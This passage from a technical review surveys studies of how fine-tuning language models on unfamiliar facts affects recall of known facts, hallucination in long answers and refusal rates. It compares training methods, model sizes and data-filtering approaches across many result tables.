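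| Undoing weight changes | Few in the test (15.2%) | Partly (accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%) | Testing how many weights to reset; the model collapses if it is too many |

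## Results across models, sizes and training methods

Training on unknown or unfamiliar facts lowered short-answer accuracy in every model in the table below. "Full" training updates all the weights. The last column gives losses in percentage points or, where marked "relative", as a percentage of the comparison model's accuracy.

| Study | Model | Size | Training | Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
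| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | Not published | Full, 50 epochs | All Unknown: end of training against best point | 11.7 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Llama-2 | 7B | Full or LoRA | Less familiar half of MMLU history against more familiar half | 5.8 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Mistral | 7B | Full or LoRA | Same | 9.3 |
| Gong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 8B | To convergence | Only Unknown against only Known | 13.7 |
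| Gong and colleagues | Mistral | 7B | To convergence | Same | 16.5 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | Full, to convergence | Half Unknown against Known facts alone | 17.8 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 7B and 8B | Full, to convergence | Same | 11–12 |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | 1B | Full, 3 epochs | One attribute unknown against all known | 50% relative |
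| Dang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | Full, 3 epochs | Same | 54% relative |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen3 | 8B | Full, 1 epoch | Same | 81% relative |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 32B | Full, 1 epoch | Same | 74% relative |
| Ye and colleagues | LLaMA-3 | 8B | Full, 1 epoch | Never-correct facts against the 25–50% group | 12.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | LLaMA-3 | 70B | Full, 1 epoch | Same | 14.2 |

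These losses cannot be used to rank the models, because the studies measure different things. The 54% loss for Qwen 2.5 is relative to its starting score, which fell 29 points, from 54.0% to 24.9%. The choice of test questions matters even more. The PaLM 2-S model in the first row lost over three times as much on HighlyKnown questions, the only kind used for the Kaplan figures. The Ghosal figures come from the best stopping point, so they leave out any damage from training too long.

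### Does the effect shrink in larger models?

Only comparisons within a study can show whether model size matters, and their results conflict. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, when training included unknown facts, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts fell by about a third less in the two larger models than in the 1.5B model. The three models had similar baselines, with 95–97% accuracy on these facts after training on known facts alone. The difference was smaller for MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy fell by about 21 points in the 1.5B model and 18 to 19 points in the other two.

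Dang and colleagues found that the two larger models lost more accuracy than the smallest on the attribute whose training facts were all unknown. After one epoch, accuracy on it was 52% below the baseline in the 1.5B model, 81% below in the 8B model and 74% below in the 32B model, although the two larger models trained at half the learning rate. This may be because larger models learn more from a single epoch. On the other attributes, accuracy fell by 2 to 3% at every size. On real Wikidata questions, it fell by 7%, 13% and 10% in order of model size, but the results varied too much between runs to show a trend.

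For LLaMA-3, the effect of model size depends on the questions. On the location relations used in training, the gap between training on facts the model never answered correctly and training on moderately familiar facts grew from 12.1 points at 8B to 14.2 at 70B. On the 14 other relations, it shrank from 7.5 points to 4.8.

The effect persists in larger models, but it does not consistently grow or shrink as models get larger. The largest model with published figures here is LLaMA-3-70B. Ye and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and report that accuracy again declined once the training set passed a certain size, though that size varied.

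A larger model does have an advantage on any given dataset, because fewer of the facts are unknown to it. LLaMA-3-8B never correctly completed 24% of the location facts available for training, compared with 16% for the 70B version. A developer who switches to the larger model would therefore train on fewer unknown facts without changing the data. This difference also complicates the comparison above, because the facts that the 70B model never completes correctly are fewer and probably more obscure.

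### Training with LoRA

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each fixed weight matrix and trains only those two. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, determines how many weights it trains.

Training so few weights protects old facts only a little. In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with self-distillation, the LoRA adapter (the added matrices) had rank 64, and the model scored about 5 points higher than with full fine-tuning on held-out facts. With a smaller adapter of rank 16, the model learned about as many unknown facts, but the advantage was only 3.4 points.

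Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA on random mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts gave slightly worse results than full fine-tuning. LLaMA-3-8B scored 57.8% with LoRA and 58.7% with full fine-tuning on the location questions, and 51.5% and 53.9% on the other relations. These runs do not isolate the effect of the unknown facts.

### How many new facts can an adapter take?

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers for 10 epochs. Before and after training, they sorted 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, into HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and Unknown.

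With the adapter trained only on the new facts, the model answered 98% of them correctly, even when there were 3,000.

In the next table, "gained" counts facts that went from Unknown to HighlyKnown, and "lost" counts facts that went the other way, out of 2,732 that were HighlyKnown at the start. The gains include facts from the training set, which stayed in the test. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks the one true answer from a list.

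| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | Gained | Lost | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 153 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 111 | 409 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 | 512 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 185 | 314 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 213 | 618 | 65.9 | 27.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 748 | 802 | 65.5 | 29.7 |
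| 500 | 10 | 568 | 1,134 | 55.4 | 29.6 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Not reported | Not reported | 57.9 | 29.4 |
| 3,000 | 10 | Not reported | Not reported | 55.4 | 26.3 |

In every row that gives counts, the model lost more HighlyKnown facts than it gained. But the damage did not rise steadily with the number of new facts. Ten new facts did more harm than a hundred to both the HighlyKnown facts and the MMLU score, and ten were enough to cause most of the drop in the TruthfulQA score.

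This is partly because a tiny training set can push the model towards a few answers. After training on ten facts, the model gave about half as many different answers as before, and one of them, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times in roughly 210,000 responses.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts, because this gave the best balance of gains and losses when they counted every change of category. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the share of facts that moved to a lower category from 23.5% to 14.9%. However, the model learned only 48% of the new facts, which could explain much of the improvement. In every comparison in the table, adding ten known facts per new fact also increased the number of HighlyKnown facts lost.

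This seems to contradict the experiments in which known facts protected a model. One difference is that those experiments mostly held the amount of data fixed, whereas here the known facts were added to the unknown ones. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts for each raised the number of weight updates from about 310 to about 3,400. The extra updates cannot fully explain the result, because the runs with a single new fact made ten updates with or without the known facts, yet the losses rose from 5 to 153 when known facts were added.

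The experiment also has no run on known facts alone, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from unknown facts and how much from training an instruction-following model on bare short answers at a high learning rate. The drop in refusals suggests the second cause. Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total. Training on one new fact cut this to 758, and adding ten known facts cut it to zero, so training on unknown facts is evidently not necessary to make a model stop declining.

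Limited adapter capacity is an unlikely cause. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random sequences and found that most could store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with nearly 4 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. A rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.8 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could store more than 1,000 bits for each of 3,000 facts. Picking one answer out of a million takes only about 20 bits.

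### Losses without any Unknown facts

An earlier LoRA experiment shows that a model can lose well-known facts even when its training data contain no Unknown facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used SliCK to sort about 169,000 questions for Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They trained each model only on its MaybeKnown facts, stopped when test accuracy levelled off, and sorted all the questions again.

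They also sorted the questions twice with the same model before fine-tuning, to measure how many facts change category by chance. The table tracks the facts that were HighlyKnown at the start, none of which were in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Still HighlyKnown | Now MaybeKnown | Now WeaklyKnown or Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, sorted twice without training | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B after training | 79.2% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
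| LLaMA3-8B after training | 86.2% | 12.7% | 1.1% |

Chance explains most of the moves to MaybeKnown, but not the 9.3% of facts that Qwen2-7B no longer gave in any greedy answer. LLaMA3-8B lost very few facts this way. Both models still gained more facts than they lost. Qwen2-7B had 45% more HighlyKnown facts after training, mainly because it reliably recalled many of the facts it had trained on.

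Longer training also lowered accuracy somewhat. Over 25 epochs, Qwen2-7B's test accuracy peaked at 33.0% and then fell to 30.5%. PaLM 2-S lost only 0.4 points when trained on MaybeKnown facts for 50 epochs, but its training set was one-sixth the size, so it received far fewer updates. A late decline in accuracy therefore does not prove that a training set contains unknown facts.

Li and colleagues used the second sorting to choose data for another round of training. They took all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had been Unknown, and added a sample of HighlyKnown ones. Test accuracy rose from 33.0% to 33.8% overall and from 85.0% to 86.9% on HighlyKnown questions. Further rounds brought no improvement.

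### Continued pretraining compared with fine-tuning

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict every word of a text, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains it only on the answers. Dang and colleagues joined the questions and answers about their invented people into long stretches of text for the continued-pretraining runs. They tested the model with five prompts and counted a fact as known if any of the five answers was correct.

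The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models from the reported results. Each model had a different unknown attribute. The baseline was trained only on known facts.

| Training | Baseline | Unknown attribute | Loss (points) | Average loss on other attributes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 54.0 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| Continued pretraining, standard settings | 55.7 | 51.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
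| Batch size 1 instead of 16 | 41.7 | 4.8 | 37.0 | 2.1 |
| Sequences of 32 tokens instead of 512 | 49.0 | 9.6 | 39.4 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much data | 71.7 | 8.7 | 63.0 | 3.7 |

Continued pretraining did more damage than fine-tuning when it made more updates. In each of the last three rows, which raise the number of updates by a factor of 10 to 16, the model lost 80 to 90% of its baseline accuracy on the unknown attribute, even though the test was more lenient than the one for fine-tuning. With standard settings, continued pretraining looks much safer than fine-tuning, but it probably made very few updates. If it used the same 4,000 questions as fine-tuning, at about 25 tokens each, they would fill only about 12 batches, while three epochs of fine-tuning take 375 updates.

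Continued pretraining therefore does not by itself protect the model once it has trained for long enough. The comparison used only question-and-answer text. Ordinary documents would state the facts in more varied ways and surround them with other material, which could change the result. But the early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw came from training on biographies, so prose does not prevent the harm either.

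### Cases with little or no harm

Very small training sets do not show the usual pattern. In one set of runs by Ye and colleagues with 240 examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 55.3% after training on facts it never got right and 54.0% after training on the facts it knew best. The order was the same on the other relations, at 52.4% and 50.7%. Training on moderately familiar facts still gave higher scores than either, at 59.3% and 55.4%. After training on the 240 never-correct facts, the model could answer only about 29 of them, compared with about 318 of the 1,920 in the larger set. The model may have learned the question format from the small set before it had learned enough new facts to do damage.

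Mistral-7B differed from Llama in one result. After Pletenev and colleagues taught Mistral a single new fact, along with paraphrases or known facts, 16 to 20% of facts moved to a higher category and 11 to 15% moved to a lower one. In all the equivalent Llama runs, more facts moved down than up. Learning one fact can hardly have taught a model thousands of others, so most of these changes probably reflect chance or a new way of answering. Mistral's benchmark scores did fall when the number of new facts rose to ten.

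Two exceptions from Kaplan and colleagues are harder to explain by noise or too little training. In the first, training on a million invented places with random identifiers did little harm. This limits the claim that new facts do harm, because most of the experiments that found damage used far fewer new facts. In the second, the model recalled WeaklyKnown facts better when its training set included Unknown facts. This affects few questions, because only 5% of the facts in that study's development set were WeaklyKnown.

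## Results with instruction data and long answers

Most of the experiments so far train a model on single facts with short answers. Developers more often use instruction data, which mixes factual requests, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", with creative ones, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The answers can be several paragraphs long.

### Many claims in one answer

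A long answer usually mixes claims the model knows with claims it does not. Becker and colleagues split about 3,500 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset into 64,301 claims, an average of 18.5 per answer. About 62% of these claims require factual knowledge, while the rest are opinions, context or general reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model did not reliably know 8,199 of the claims, or 13% of the total. However, roughly two thirds of the answers contain at least one such claim, so deleting every affected answer would remove most of the data.

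To find the unknown claims, a stronger model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counts as known if the base model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to at most two. For example, one training answer includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the claim counts as unknown even though it is true.

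Some of the labels are wrong. For 19% of the claims labeled "unknown", the base model never contradicted the claim, but too few of its answers supported it. One claim labeled "unknown" is about when Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the claim still counts as unknown because the model answered three of the questions with the name of a different city.

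Scoring a long answer also requires checking each claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used method, which breaks an answer into statements that each contain one piece of information and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. For an answer y that contains the set of claims A_y, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that the source supports) / |A_y|

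The model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. Grading whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. The later studies in this section use automatic checking.

The original FActScore leaves out refusals, whereas Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 prompts, and on average half of the claims in each answer are supported. Its original FActScore is 50%, but counting the 200 refusals as fully supported raises it to 70%. The percentages of supported claims below therefore cover only the prompts a model answered, unless stated otherwise.

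Neither version rewards a model for giving more information. A model that states two safe facts scores higher than one that states twenty, eighteen of them true. The scores also count false claims about facts the base model did not know, while the question-answering experiments measure only correct answers lost after fine-tuning.

### Training on answers from a better-informed source

Schulman expected small models to make more things up after training on the output of a larger model that knows more. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with short trivia questions. They had the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA each answer the training questions. They kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", which gave one training set per model. They then trained the 7B model on each set.

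Training on the larger model's set led to 125% more wrong answers on average, over runs of one to five epochs. After five epochs, the 7B model gave 1,134 wrong answers out of 17,524, compared with 426 when trained on its own set. But training on the larger model's set also led to more correct answers, 7,475 compared with 6,614.

The larger model knew more of the answers, so its set probably contained fewer examples of "I don't know". The 7B model may therefore have simply learned to answer more often. After five epochs, it answered 1,569 more questions than the model trained on its own set and got 861 more right, so a little more than half of the extra answers were correct. An experiment with the same number of "I don't know" examples in both sets could distinguish between the two explanations.

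In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with long answers. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. Retrieval improved accuracy, raising the base model's FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4% on another 183 people. They then fine-tuned the model on each set of biographies and tested it without retrieval.

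The model trained on the more accurate biographies was 35.7% accurate, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on biographies it wrote itself. Both gave about 13.5 correct facts per biography, but the first made 23.7 errors and the second 21.8. The quality of the training biographies can't explain the extra errors, because the first model's were more accurate. Still, a gap of 2.2 points on 183 people is small.

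The gap was larger when the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant. The table shows the results on biographies.

| Training answers | FActScore (%) | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five solved examples) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Human-written | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The base model's own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
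| Its own for factual requests, human-written for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Part of the drop after training on human answers comes from longer answers. The model gave more correct facts than before, but it nearly doubled its errors. Training on the mixed set instead of the human answers removed 7.3 errors per biography and only 1.2 correct facts, and the model followed instructions about equally well. On a third set of factual requests, however, training on human and mixed answers led to almost the same scores, 54.4% and 54.2%.

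Neither study sorted individual facts by whether the model already knew them. Both assume that a better-informed source adds facts the model doesn't know. This is plausible, but such a source may also write longer or more confident answers.

### Varying the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues changed the share of known claims directly by building three versions of a training set for Qwen 3 4B. Each version has the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Known claims make up 100%, 50% or 0% of the claims that require factual knowledge, depending on the version. Claims that don't require factual knowledge stay in all three.

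If an answer contains eight known factual claims and two unknown ones, the 100% version keeps the eight known claims. The 50% version keeps both unknown claims and two known ones, and the 0% version keeps only the two unknown claims.

They tested the models on two sets of 500 prompts. One set, WildHalu, covers people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The other consists of requests for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page.

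| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: supported (%) | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

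The model trained only on known claims had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, by about 6 points on WildHalu and 12 on biographies. Its biographies also contained far less information, with about 4,000 fewer unsupported claims and 1,600 fewer supported ones than the 50% model's.

Refusals changed the most. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the 100% model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4.

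One possible reason is that only the 100% set gives the model a consistent rule, which is to refuse when it lacks knowledge. The answers in that set contain only facts the model knows, and the refusals are mostly for prompts about which it knows less. In the other two sets, many answers also state facts the model does not know, so a lack of knowledge no longer separates the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer.

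Results on unanswerable questions fit this explanation. On questions about invented concepts, the 50% and 0% models refused to answer about as often as a model with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 100% model recognised such questions much more reliably.

This is close to Schulman's original conjecture. The models trained for only five epochs, or roughly 325 weight updates, so they may have learned few of the unknown claims, though Becker and colleagues did not test how many. If they did learn few, interference from newly learned facts would be a less likely cause than a change in when the model attempts an answer.

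### Are the answers themselves more accurate?

A model can raise its share of supported claims just by refusing the hardest prompts. With refusals left out, as in the original FActScore, an average of about 47% of the claims in each biography were supported for the 100% model and 37% for the 50% model. But the 100% model wrote about 200 fewer biographies than the 50% model.

If only about 22% of the claims in the 50% model's biographies of those 200 people were supported, the two models would be equally accurate on everyone else. That figure is plausible, since ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest in tests by Min and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that unknown claims affect when a model answers, but it doesn't establish that they make its remaining answers less accurate.

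### Why half and none give similar results

The 50% and 0% models differ by less than half a percentage point on both tests. This may seem to conflict with the PaLM 2-S experiment, where training only on Unknown facts did much more harm than training on data that was half Unknown.

How the researchers built the sets probably explains much of this. In the ten-claim example, the 50% and 0% versions contain the same two unknown claims, and the 50% version only adds two known ones. Known claims outnumber unknown ones by about four to one in the full dataset, so many answers probably follow this pattern. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, by contrast, going from half Unknown to all Unknown doubled the number of Unknown facts.

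Answer length may also hide some of the harm, because the 0% model's share of supported claims might have been lower if its answers had been as long as the 50% model's. The researchers did not control the number of claims per training answer, which was lowest in the 0% set. On WildHalu, the 0% model made about 12 claims per answer, compared with 16 for the 50% model. Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, because models usually start with the facts they are most likely to get right. Min and colleagues found that accuracy declined towards the end of a biography for every model they tested.

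The 0% model gave fewer supported claims in total than the 50% model, with 23% fewer on WildHalu and 14% fewer on biographies. The known claims in the 50% set were therefore useful, even though they did not raise the percentage of claims that were supported.

The 100% model had the longest training answers, so the length difference cannot explain its advantage in the same way. But the comparison covers only one base model and one dataset, and labelling errors probably left some known claims in the "0%" set.

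### Removing unknown claims from instruction data

Becker and colleagues also compared four ways of changing the Open Assistant answers before training.

- FLAME replaces the answers to factual requests with the base model's own.
- UNIT-cut keeps the human answers but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answers and removes claims that Wikipedia does not support.
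- Recall Rewrite keeps the human answers but removes claims that fail the test with five questions. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

| Training answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: supported (%) | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
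| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2 | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1 | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

UNIT-cut gives the best evidence that filtering can make the answers themselves more accurate. The model trained on filtered answers made about a third fewer unsupported claims in its biographies than the model trained on the original answers (roughly 6,100, down from 9,000), and just as many supported ones. Selective refusal cannot explain this, because the model refused almost nothing. But the filter also shortened and reworded the training answers, so removing unknown facts may not be the only cause.

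Recall Rewrite has the highest percentages, but much of its advantage on biographies comes from refusals. Becker and colleagues trained another version with 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302. It refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. This version was still more accurate than the model trained on the original answers, by more than its refusals can explain. Excluding refusals, about 42% of the claims in its average biography were supported. The model trained on the original answers could average at most about 38% over the same number of biographies, and only if every claim in the ones left out was false.

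Caution also makes the Recall Rewrite model refuse some requests that are not factual questions. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. But its average over four general tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions was only 0.9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

FLAME did not improve on the original answers in either test, although it did in the earlier experiment with Llama 2 70B. One likely reason is that a model's own answers contain false claims, and training on them may reinforce them. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but removes unsupported claims, and it did better. A 4B model probably makes more false claims than a 70B one, so FLAME may work better with large models. Nobody has tested this by applying the same method to models of both sizes.

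More instruction data did not solve the problem either. Qwen 3 4B trained on Tülu 3, a much larger collection, scored 79.1% on WildHalu and 34.4% on biographies, close to the results for the original Open Assistant answers.

Another approach leaves doubtful claims in the data but limits how strongly the model learns them. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) penalizes the model for becoming too confident in facts that an automatic check marks as poorly supported. The paper reports better results on factual tests than ordinary fine-tuning. But its question-answering tests supply retrieved passages, which means they do not measure what the model can recall from its weights. The penalty also depends on how well supported a fact is, not on whether the model already knew it.

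### Preference and reinforcement training

Most assistants go through further training after supervised fine-tuning. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

DPO can also teach a model to state facts it does not know. In a biography experiment, Lin and colleagues used retrieval-backed biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. The resulting model had a FActScore of 23.5% and made 34.9 errors per biography, compared with 35.7% and 23.7 errors after fine-tuning on the retrieval-backed biographies alone. When they instead used the more accurate of the model's own biographies as the preferred answers, FActScore was 41.6%, higher than the base model's.

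Preference training for general helpfulness had a milder effect. It raised the number of errors in the 70B model's biographies from 26.8 to 35.0, partly because the biographies became about 22% longer. The number of correct facts also rose, from 21.1 to 24.6. Adding pairs that favour accurate answers reduced the errors to 30.3 with almost no loss of correct facts.

The results for a more recent assistant, OLMo 3 7B, are more encouraging. Becker and colleagues tested the versions its developers published after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

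| OLMo 3 after | WildHalu: supported (%) | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9 | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 |
| DPO | 76.6 | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 |

On biographies, the later training stages greatly reduced the share of unsupported claims. The model learned to refuse many requests, but it also made more supported claims about the people it still described than it had made when it described nearly everyone. An evaluation run right after supervised fine-tuning can therefore overstate how many false claims the finished assistant will make.

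On WildHalu, the later stages hardly changed the percentage. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model themselves, Recall Rewrite raised the percentage from 77.9% with the original Open Assistant answers to 82.7%. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised it from 37.3% to 47.3%, less than the finished OLMo 3 achieved. Removing unknown claims may therefore still help before these later stages, but the researchers did not test the two together.

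### Does instruction training make a model lose known facts?

Kaplan and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning makes a model lose facts it knew, which false claims in long answers do not show. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 Alpaca instructions and used another language model to find facts in the data and turn them into short questions. They then measured accuracy on 229 held-out questions that the base model had answered reliably under SliCK.

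They compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation and with training only the attention layers, two remedies that had worked on single facts. The table shows accuracy on known facts before training and after five epochs. After four epochs, a judge also compared the model's answer to each instruction with a reference answer. The last column gives the share of instructions on which the judge preferred the model's answer, counting ties as half. The base model scored 38.8% on this measure.

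| Training | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (pp) | Below the highest accuracy in any run (pp) | Preferred answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1 | 79.5 | −2.6 | 7.4 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 85.2 | +3.1 | 1.7 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 81.7 | 86.0 | +4.3 | 0.9 | 47.2 |

Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its early peak but ended only 2.6 points below the base model's, a difference of six questions out of 229. The model probably reached that peak because it became better at answering questions.

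The comparison between methods is somewhat stronger. At the end of training, the model with self-distillation answered 13 more questions correctly than the ordinary one, and the attention-only model answered 15 more. Self-distillation did not make the general answers worse, but training only the attention layers reduced preferred answers by about 3 points. That drop is uncertain, because the base model's score varied by up to 2 points between evaluations.

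The early peak followed by a decline matches the experiments with single facts. But Kaplan and colleagues did not train a model on Alpaca with the unknown facts removed, so some of the decline may come from other effects of instruction training.
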